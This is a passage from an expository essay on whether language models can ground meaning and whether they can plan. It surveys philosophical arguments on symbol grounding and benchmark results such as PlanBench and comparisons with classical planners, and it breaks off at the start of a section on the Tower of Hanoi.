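Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, the purpose for which someone uses it. Understanding is recovering i from e. An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. "It's cold in here" always concerns the temperature, but one speaker may want somebody to shut the window and another may be complaining about the landlord. A system trained only on form receives many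 examples of e but none of either kind of meaning, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how expressions relate to meaning, however much text it gets.

In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

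How long the deception lasts depends on what A wants to talk about. Small talk is easy, because a reply only needs to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how well it worked. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It can only recall that B often responded to similar messages with praise, so it sends some. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who begs for help making a weapon from some sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

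Bender and Koller also describe a test that, unlike the castaway example, involves no social interaction. A model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program's inputs and outputs. They argue that asking this model to run a program would be absurdly unfair, because someone who knows what Java code means can say what it does, and the code alone does not include that information. Colleagues pointed out that real code on GitHub contains unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to interpret these tests might work out what Java means, but they counted the tests as partial grounding rather than pure form.

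Bender and Koller say that their argument does not cover training data that goes beyond form, such as photographs paired with text or sentences that people have labelled as following from one another. The argument therefore bears most directly on narrow scaling, and critics have pressed them on how far it applies to a model after reinforcement learning and tool use. They also named a result that would seem to count against them. If models trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on matched translations, then either meaning can be learned from form or accurate translation does not require meaning.

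### The argument in numbered steps

In October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* described researchers as still "deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write. One reason the dispute has lasted so long is that the argument combines claims that experiments could test with claims that they could not. In outline it runs:

1. A language model learns only from linguistic form. (Empirical)
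2. A word means something to a system only if the word is connected to what it is about, in a way that does not depend on other words alone or on an outside reader's interpretation. (Philosophical)
3. Learning from form alone cannot create such a connection. (Partly philosophical, partly empirical)
4. Therefore a language model's words mean nothing to the model itself. (Conclusion)

Whether a model learns only from form depends on how developers build it. GPT-2 did, but a model that also trains on images does not. Even for text-only models, the claim is doubtful if they were trained with reinforcement learning on code, because the reward depends on what the program does.

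People accept that meaning requires a connection to the world because of cases like the dictionary, where the learner seems plainly stuck, but no experiment could establish it. Some philosophers hold that an expression's meaning consists in the inferences it supports, so someone who can reason correctly with "larger" and "smaller" already knows much of what they mean. On that view, a system could learn at least part of a word's meaning from language alone.

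The claim that linguistic form alone cannot connect words to the world is partly philosophical, because it depends on what counts as a connection. It is also partly empirical, because it depends on how much information about the world survives in the patterns of text and how much of that information training can extract.

### Five senses of grounding

"Grounding" has several meanings, and people on different sides often use different ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five meanings in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Language models represent tokens as vectors, which are lists of numbers. They think Harnad's problem also applies to vectors, since going from one list of numbers to another seems no better than going from one symbol to another.

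| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city of Paris |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of sight, sound or movement | "Football" and the feel of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation and another's | Two people checking that they mean the same dog |
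| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A medical program that looks up symptoms in a database |

A company that describes its chatbot as "grounded" in search results is using the epistemic sense. The search may well make the answers more accurate, but it doesn't solve Harnad's problem, because the documents it retrieves are also text. Bender and Koller's emphasis on intent is closer to the communicative sense.

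Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects representations to things in the world. The other kinds of grounding link one representation to another, which leaves open how the second comes to be about anything. They apply this argument even to the sensorimotor grounding that Harnad recommends, and support it with a thought experiment. Suppose implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its representation of "football" would be linked to images of pitches and to the movements of kicking. But the network would never have touched a ball and, like a language model, would have only records of other people's contact with the world, although much richer ones.

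Coelho Mollo and Millière favour theories on which a representation refers to something through a combination of causes and history. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke does not represent fire until some system uses it for that purpose. The system must also have acquired this use through learning or evolution, because that history gives the representation a function it can fail to perform, and without possible failure nothing could count as a mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models may meet these conditions without a body or a camera, which amounts to denying that form alone can never connect words to what they refer to. They do not claim that such models would understand anything.

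Coelho Mollo and Millière's criticism of Harnad seems slightly too strong. In 1990 he described the link between a category and its members as purely causal and attributed it to a history of interaction with the objects, which is not far from their own account. The remaining difference is that Harnad requires the system itself to have interacted with horses, while Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that learning from people who have might be enough.

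### Harnad on ChatGPT

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) told GPT-4 during a long dialogue that it was as ungrounded as a dictionary. The meaning of a dictionary's words depends on the lexicographers who wrote it, and in his view the meaning of GPT-4's words depends in the same way on the people who wrote its training text.

Harnad rejected the suggestion that a model might at least have indirect grounding, the kind that "zebra" gets from "horse" and "stripes". In his example, a woman is alone on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. She can learn which are safe by trial and error, at some risk. Someone who already knows can spare her that risk by telling her to avoid the ones with red spots, but only because she already knows what red and spots are. GPT-4 could give her the same advice and she could use it, but Harnad held that the sentence would be grounded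 in her head and completely ungrounded in the model.

Harnad also distinguishes two versions of Turing's test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person. T2 involves only written conversation, while T3 adds everything a person can do with a body, including recognising and handling the things they talk about. Harnad disagrees with Searle about robots. Searle can take the computer's place because any device, including a man with a rule book, can run the same program. He could not take the place of a whole robot, because its cameras and arms are not programs, so Harnad thinks the Chinese Room has no force against a machine that passes T3. He treats consciousness as a further problem, because understanding a sentence feels like something and he doubts that even building a machine that passed T3 would explain why.

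He admitted that GPT-4's performance surprised him, and said that nobody understood how an ungrounded system could do so much. He offered several guesses, mostly about regularities in language that appear only in enormous quantities of text. The sentence "The cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat, but he wondered whether the pattern across billions of sentences might resemble the world they describe. If so, a model trained on text could pick up some of the world's structure. Experiments on models' internal maps have tried to establish this.

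By December 2025 he had gone further, writing in a blog post, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), that language models pass the verbal test, although "by cheating with a superhuman database of texts" that grounded people had produced. He still holds his view of meaning, but he can no longer cite the models' failure in conversation as evidence for it.

### From meaning to competence

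Suppose that a language model's words do mean nothing to it. It still does not follow that scaling cannot produce AGI, if AGI is defined by what a system can do. That conclusion needs two more premises:

5. A system whose words mean nothing to it must fail at some task that people can do. (Empirical)
6. AGI has to be able to do that task. (True or false depending on the definition of AGI)

Searle does not support the claim about failure, and his thought experiment assumes the opposite. If he is right, a machine could do all of the world's office work without understanding any of it. That lack of understanding might matter a great deal morally and scientifically, but the machine would still meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

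Harnad wrote in his 1990 paper that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind. If ungrounded symbols could produce all the performance that AI researchers want, there would be no reason to demand that the symbols have meaning. He argued similarly in another blog post, *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, where he distinguished understanding from the usefulness of a tool. But he also suspected in 1990 that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and vision. Programs of the time could describe a scene convincingly and then fail to infer that a telephone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. He blamed such errors on ungrounded symbols and expected them to keep appearing however many facts programmers added. If he was right, similarly absurd errors should persist as language models grow, which researchers can check.

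Bender and Koller made the clearest prediction, that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", whether or not passing would show intelligence. They argued that people constantly have new things to say about a changing world, so a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This step is weak, because a finite mechanism can handle an unlimited number of new cases if it captures the right pattern. An adding machine, Searle's own example of a machine that understands nothing, correctly answers sums that nobody has asked it before without having memorised them. Testing is needed to find out whether the patterns in text are rich enough to handle Bender and Koller's examples of coconuts and bears.

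The phrase "sufficiently sensitive" creates another difficulty, because a defender of the claim can dismiss any test a model passes as not sensitive enough. The claim has content only if someone names the test beforehand, as Bender and Koller did with the catapult, the bear, the Java program and translation. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models were already giving plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and in their version of the story the castaways might never notice the octopus.

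A fair test also has to distinguish a lack of meaning from a lack of input. Bender and Koller point out that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, but a person who knows what a coconut is could not do so by telegraph either. A text-only model's failures are therefore informative only when the text contains all the necessary information and a person reading it would succeed.

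If failures of that kind disappear and only physical ones remain, whether a system counts as AGI will depend on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only non-physical work, so a system could meet it without passing Harnad's T3. Hendrycks and colleagues give vision and hearing a tenth of the total score each, so a text-only model could reach 80% at most. ARC Prize requires the ability to acquire any skill a person can. If that includes cooking or carpentry, then regardless of what its words mean to it, no system will qualify until it can act in the physical world.

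## Replies to the grounding argument

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Anyone who agrees has to reject some premise of the grounding argument, but people reject different ones. Some think a word's history connects it to the world, no matter who or what produces it. Others think meaning does not require such a connection, and still others think text preserves enough of the world's structure for a model to recover it. A simpler objection is that current models learn from much more than text.

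### Words with a history

The grounding argument assumes that learning from linguistic form alone cannot connect a word to what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) dispute this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* In their example, ants at a picnic happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a friend called Luke texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has made a statement about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though it is false because Kurt Gödel proved that result.

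Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article containing the same mistake. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, "Peano" in his message would refer to Gödel, since Gödel fits the description. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that it refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This view, known as externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam observed that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they rely on experts to know the difference.

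A language model trained on Luke's article would get the name from the same source as Luke did. Its training text, unlike the ants' tracks, consists of words that people used to refer to things. On this view, a model's words can refer despite its lack of experience, provided it belongs to the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do belong. Models converse in fairly ordinary ways, which counts in their favour, but a speaker may also need an implicit intention to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against setting a higher standard for models than for young children, who refer to things without being able to explain how.

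Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think this reply fails because an intention is also needed. They cite Kripke's own example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. The name has a long history, but the man is not talking about the emperor, because he does not intend to use the name as others have. They hold that intentions also settle ambiguities, such as whether a woman who says a bat is stuck in the window means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a model cannot have such intentions, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector in both cases.

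This last point is true only of the model's first step. Later layers adjust each vector to the surrounding words, so "bat" has different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. The difference affects what the model writes next, which is part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say an intention does. Philosophers have no agreed test for whether the difference counts as an intention.

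*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a position between these two. Like Harnad, it attributes the grounding to the people who wrote the training text, but it adds that they ground words partly by holding one another accountable for what they say. It argues that a model can weaken the connection between words and the world by producing falsehoods but cannot strengthen it.

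The two sides of this disagreement are partly asking different questions. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words refer, and set aside whether the model refers to anything by using them. Harnad was concerned with what words mean to the system, so he could agree that "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano and still hold that it means nothing to the model. Externalism is therefore a good answer to the claim that form can never carry reference, but it does little to refute Harnad's conclusion.

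### Meaning as a web of concepts

A more radical reply is that many words mean something without being connected to any object. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the examples of "justice", which has no object to point to, and "aphid-sized accordion", which is easy to understand although no such thing exists. Even "postage stamp" depends less on its objects than it seems to. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because somebody pays for it to have a letter delivered. The meaning of "stamp" depends on its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery".

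In philosophy, conceptual role theory holds that a symbol gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols. The standard example is the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Most people who use the equation can't say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass still have meaning. In the same way, the symbol AND means logical conjunction only because of how it combines with TRUE and FALSE.

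If meaning consists of such relations, a model could learn it from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They conclude that researchers cannot tell what meanings a model has from its training data or design alone, and must examine how its internal states relate to one another. They also accept that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including its appearance. They think reference is one optional part of a concept, so a system can have some of a word's meaning and acquire more later.

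Externalists object that the inferences people make with a word cannot determine what it refers to. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth would have made the same inferences using the word "water" but referred to different liquids. Mandelkern and Linzen accept this argument, so two of the main defences of language models conflict over words like "water". Conceptual role is more convincing for words like "justice" and "contract", which make up much of the vocabulary of office work.

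Benjamin Spiegel, a computer scientist at Brown University, raises a different doubt in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), suggesting that a model could get the relations right without grasping meaning. People reject "the fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges and apples are. A model could instead learn a special grammatical rule that allows apples in fridges but not fridges in apples. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every case.

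But with 10,000 nouns, the rules would have to cover about 100 million ordered pairs for the phrase "is in" alone. A list of rough sizes needs only 10,000 entries and gives most of the same answers. Spiegel himself argues that training favours whatever is easiest to learn, which in this case is probably something like size. Knowledge of size would still not include what a fridge looks like, but it would be knowledge about fridges rather than about grammar.

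### Colours and compass points

Words that occur together tend to refer to things that occur together. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) quotes Anders Søgaard, who gives the example of a hiking trip, which people describe with words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping". If this holds generally, the arrangement of words in a model should resemble the arrangement of things in the world. Training on form alone would then provide at least part of the missing connection between words and things.

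Colour is a convenient test because scientists have measured how similar colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the similarities between the vectors for 18 common colour words in three text-only models with the similarities between the colours themselves. They represented the colours in a space with three dimensions: light to dark, red to green and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space corresponds to how different they look.

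Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between the language model BERT and human colour vision. They measured it with a rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated orderings and 1 for identical ones. In ordinary sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.26. This means BERT and human vision agree roughly 63% of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more alike, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant. An older method, fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, so much of the structure comes from simple patterns in word use. Larger versions of BERT generally did better than smaller ones.

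Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, went further and asked whether a model could use such a structure. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 prompts containing small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with the 1's position, such as "north" or "east", and then tested the models on directions left out of the prompts, such as "south". They did the same with colours, giving the amounts of red, green and blue as numbers. The models' parameters did not change, so the models had only the examples in the prompt to learn from.

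A model might pass by remembering web pages that list colour codes. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also rotated each world, so that "north" might point east, "east" south and so on. A model that relies on relations should adapt, just as a person wrongly told that east is north would conclude that west is south. In a third version they assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations.

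| Words left out of the examples | Guessing within the category | GPT-2, largest version | GPT-3, true world | GPT-3, rotated | GPT-3, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down and similar | 16% | 14% | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 13% | 13% | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | under 1% | 10% | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 was wrong most of the time, even with generous scoring that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". But rotating the world barely changed its scores, while scrambling it cut them by at least half. GPT-3 had learned from text how directions and colours relate to one another, and could apply those relations to a new arrangement. GPT-2, which had about a hundredth as many parameters, mostly could not.

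### Newman's objection

The rotated worlds also show the main weakness of the structural reply. If GPT-3 does equally well when "north" points east, its knowledge of the relations cannot by itself determine which way north is. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a general version of this objection against Bertrand Russell's view that science describes only the structure of the world. He argued that the members of almost any large enough collection stand in some relation with a given structure. For example, a model might arrange "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" in a line, but that line matches four house prices, or four people in order of height, as well as it matches four temperatures.

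*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) found that models' word representations resemble patterns of human brain activity. It replies that Newman's objection applies only to the claim that *some* relation matches. If researchers specify the relation in advance, such as how similar two colours look, a match is not guaranteed. The match disappeared with the shuffled colours and random worlds, which confirms this. So these results are not trivial, but they don't show that a model's word "red" is about red.

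Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that whether a match between a system's internal structure and the world's counts as representation depends on how the system uses it. Rats have brain cells that respond to particular places, and the connections between these cells mirror the distances between the places. Many philosophers accept that the cells represent places because the rat uses this internal map to find its way, and succeeds only if the map is accurate. Williams thinks a text-only model could meet a similar condition, but he notes that its tasks all involve text, so its success might depend on matching the structure of language, which happens to resemble the structure of the world, rather than the structure of the world itself.

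A small amount of contact with the world would remove much of the ambiguity. There are 16 ways to place the eight compass words around a circle while keeping every word next to its usual neighbours. Showing someone which way north is leaves two, which are mirror images, and showing them east leaves one. Similarly, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that a few hundred grounded words could be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. Structure learned from text greatly reduces how much contact with the world a system needs, though it does not replace that contact.

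### Do vision and language models converge?

If text and images both reflect the same world, models trained separately on each might come to organise it in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, predict that they will, and that larger and better models will be more alike. Their mathematical argument concerns how often two things occur together compared with chance:

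K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of events, and appear together in 5%. By chance they would appear together in only 1%, so K is log 5. If every event produces exactly one photograph and one sentence, K has the same value for the events, the photographs and the sentences. Some common training methods make the similarity between two vectors approximate K, so a model of the photographs and a model of the sentences would end up with the same similarities.

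Huh and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten most similar captions, then counted how many of the ten matched. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest average score was 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 matches. The researchers left open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak alignment.

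They also acknowledged that real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. A description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what people see, and no photograph clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Later studies have confirmed a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that such comparisons inflate similarity scores in two ways. Long vectors can look alike by chance when there are few examples. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two models with 30 layers each have 900 chances to match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairs and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards a shared overall arrangement largely disappeared, but items that were near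 neighbours in one model still tended to be near neighbours in another.

That agreement is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with many more items to choose from. For one pairing of a vision model with a language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collection grew in the same way. With few items, a picture of a car has only a handful of other vehicles as possible neighbours, so both kinds of model place it near them. With millions, its nearest neighbour in the vision model is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed stable as the collection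 grew.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the most capable recent language models, at least as measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning, no longer aligned better with vision on the Wikipedia data. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think poor captions are partly to blame. With careful captions written by people, they found a correlation of 0.66 between 21 language models' scores on the MMLU exam and their alignment with a vision model, and 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Alignment rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But they used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their results do not challenge the finding that fine detail differs.

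Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain why these studies seem to disagree. The original hypothesis predicts complete agreement between models, but most of the evidence for it concerns shared neighbours, a much weaker kind of agreement. Similar engineering could also be mistaken for knowledge of the same world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Both scores use a measure that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction.

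Together, these results count against both the strong claim that text contains nothing about the visible world and the idea that a system could learn everything about it from text. A text-only model seems to learn which kinds of things there are and roughly how they resemble one another, but not the finer distinctions that people see. Newman's objection applies here too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about, and suggests looking at the tasks for which a system uses the representation.

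### Images, tools and actions

The simplest reply is that many current models learn from more than linguistic form, since their training includes images and tasks with scored results. When a coding agent deletes the wrong file, the program stops working and the agent's score falls. This connects the agent's use of the word "file" to actual files in a way that does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the word. Coding tasks provide no such connection for words like "coconut", which name things the agent does not act on.

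In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for a mechanism that connects words to surroundings. They found that attention heads, which carry information from one part of the input to another, gather information about the surroundings and use it to predict words, mostly in the middle layers. This also occurred in dialogues that included images, and in two modern network designs but not in an older one. The result suggests that models can learn to connect words to whatever their input contains about a scene. Critics can reply that this input is already a representation of the scene, supplied by somebody else.

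Coelho Mollo and Millière think that reference does not require a camera or a body, and that training on people's ratings gives a model its most promising contact with the world. For example, a rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will mark down an answer that names Sydney, so a fact about Australia affects the model's parameters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that a model trained this way still only predicts which tokens are likely to follow. That is a good description of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning.

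Spiegel accepts that multimodal models, which combine text with images or other kinds of data, have more contact with the world, but he doesn't think that scaling them will produce AGI. His main reason is that some problems cannot be turned into problems about symbols. People can play a whole board game with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor or wash dishes that way. He requires AGI to handle such physical problems, including repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food.

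Spiegel also criticises the common practice of training separate components for text and images and then placing their outputs in a shared space of vectors. One picture has many good descriptions, and people can carry out one instruction with many movements, so forcing each pair together loses information. The results of Koepke and colleagues support him, since text and vision models organised the same scenes differently even with long, detailed captions. Spiegel would prefer one system for all perception and another for all action, which would learn by interacting with an environment. He concedes that this would be less efficient and offers no experiment showing that it would work better.

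Robots provide some evidence, although it is hard to interpret. Koepke and colleagues list robotics among the areas where models trained only on text have helped to solve problems that seemed to require other senses. In a well-known Google system from 2022, a language model rated how useful each of a robot's skills would be for a request, and separately trained software rated how likely each skill was to succeed in the robot's current position. The knowledge of household tasks that the language model had learned from text was useful in a real kitchen, but the ability to pick up a sponge did not come from the language model, which is roughly what Spiegel would expect.

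Any approach to training robots faces a shortage of data. Huh and colleagues note that robotics has not shown the convergence they found between vision and language, and they blame slow, expensive hardware that limits how much varied data researchers can collect. If they are right, robots may be clumsy because they have too little training data, not because multimodal training is flawed. Collecting more data, which is scaling in the broad sense, could then fix the problem.

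### Would anyone notice the difference?

Some of these disagreements make no difference to what a model can do. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that a model's words could refer even if it were totally incompetent in the subject, just as a person can refer to Peano while being wrong about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's output is meaningless, but that people can still use it to gain true beliefs and even knowledge. Since the first view is compatible with a model failing a test and the second with a model passing it, no test score could decide between them.

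The structural reply can be tested by counting the examples a model needs to connect its words to a new sense, such as vision, or to a new environment. A model that has learned from text how things relate should need few, while one that has learned only about text should need nearly as many as an untrained model. GPT-3's partial success with compass directions favours the first possibility. So does earlier work cited by Huh and colleagues, in which a single linear mapping from a vision model to a language model was enough to caption images and answer questions about them well. The findings of Koepke and colleagues suggest that a few examples would not be enough to tell apart things in the same category, such as two cars of the same make in different poses.

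Spiegel's prediction about physical work is clear, but researchers would learn more from a robot's success than from its failure. If a multimodal model controlled a robot that could reliably cook and repair things in unfamiliar places, the case against scaling such models would be very weak. Failure could result from missing data, poor hardware or the lack of an embodied understanding, and researchers would have to vary one of these while holding the others fixed to find out which.

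None of these arguments identifies a computer task that a model must fail because its words are ungrounded. Harnad, like Bender and Koller, expected a lack of grounding to show in mistakes in ordinary language, but a mistake about a fridge or a coconut could equally come from too little training. For work without physical contact, a more direct test is to measure the abilities that critics say are missing, beginning with planning.

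## Planning and long tasks

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A classic example is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Lift C off A.
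2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The goal is to have A on B and B on C, and a planner that tackles these two parts separately has to undo its own work. If it puts A on B first, it can no longer move B onto C. If it puts B on C first, while C is still on A, A is stuck at the bottom. So the planner has to consider what each move will allow or block later.

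Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five in 501 and twenty in about 3 × 10²⁰, so checking every arrangement soon becomes impractical. But a Blocksworld planner can avoid this search by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This method always works but often takes more moves than necessary, and finding the shortest plan is much harder.

### PlanBench and its disguised problems

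Researchers at Arizona State University turned such problems into a test for language models, *PlanBench* (2022). They have since given many models the same 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need between 2 and 16 actions. They also test the models on Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words but keeps the logic the same. A model that relies on having read about stacking blocks, rather than working out what each action does, should struggle with the new names.

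Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported these results for models that received no worked example:

| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 solved almost none of the problems once the names were changed. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the new names back into the old ones, it solved only 10%.

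OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did far better, but it solved only 24% of 110 larger problems, each needing at least 20 actions. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan, necessarily wrong, for 54. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

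Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had built o1 from GPT-4o, which solved 36% of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones. If they were right, o1's improvement came mainly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which count as broad scaling, and little of it came from a larger model or more text.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test and later added models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. A program checked every plan. The language models had no tools, and the classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

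| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan, though it was reasonable in 2023. Familiar names still help, since every language model that solved anything did worse when random strings replaced them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the scrambling, for example by noticing that a puzzle had the structure of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Memory of similar puzzles may have helped it there. It never recognised the other four domains, where it solved 134 tasks with scrambled names and 141 with the original ones. That drop is too small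 for memory to be the main explanation.

Results differ widely between domains. In Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks and the best classical planner solved 38. In Rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. The classical planners also need less computing power, since they run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds. They remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan rather than any valid one.

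Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for such unevenness in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 planning questions of eight types, then fitted statistical models from educational testing to the answers. The best-fitting model had two separate abilities. The first is judging single steps, meaning whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is judging the whole space of possibilities, such as whether any sequence of actions could reach a given state. In the fitted model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If the first probability is 0.9 and the second is 0.2, the chance is 18%, and raising the first to 0.99 lifts it only to about 20%.

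Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability and hardly changed the second. That fits o1-preview's trouble with impossible goals, since checking single steps can't show that every plan will fail. But Huang and colleagues tested fairly small models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that a system can solve many hard tasks despite weakness in the second ability. In Blocksworld, it often used the shortcut of putting every block on the table, which doesn't require working out what is reachable.

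### Adding a checker

Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and a wrong plan can look just like a right one. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind PlanBench, describes a remedy in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model proposes a plan and a separate program tests it against the rules. If the plan fails, the program reports the fault, such as lifting a block with another on top in step 4, and the model tries again. The system outputs a plan only if it passes. Valmeekam and colleagues cite earlier tests in which this arrangement solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems, at a time when models alone did much worse.

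Proof checkers serve the same purpose in mathematics. The guarantee depends on how well someone has written down the rules, which is easy for stacking blocks and very hard for planning a wedding or a product launch. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns against relying instead on a person who repeatedly prompts the model to improve its plan. That person can't verify the plan without knowing the answer, and if they know it, their hints may be leading the model to it.

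### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

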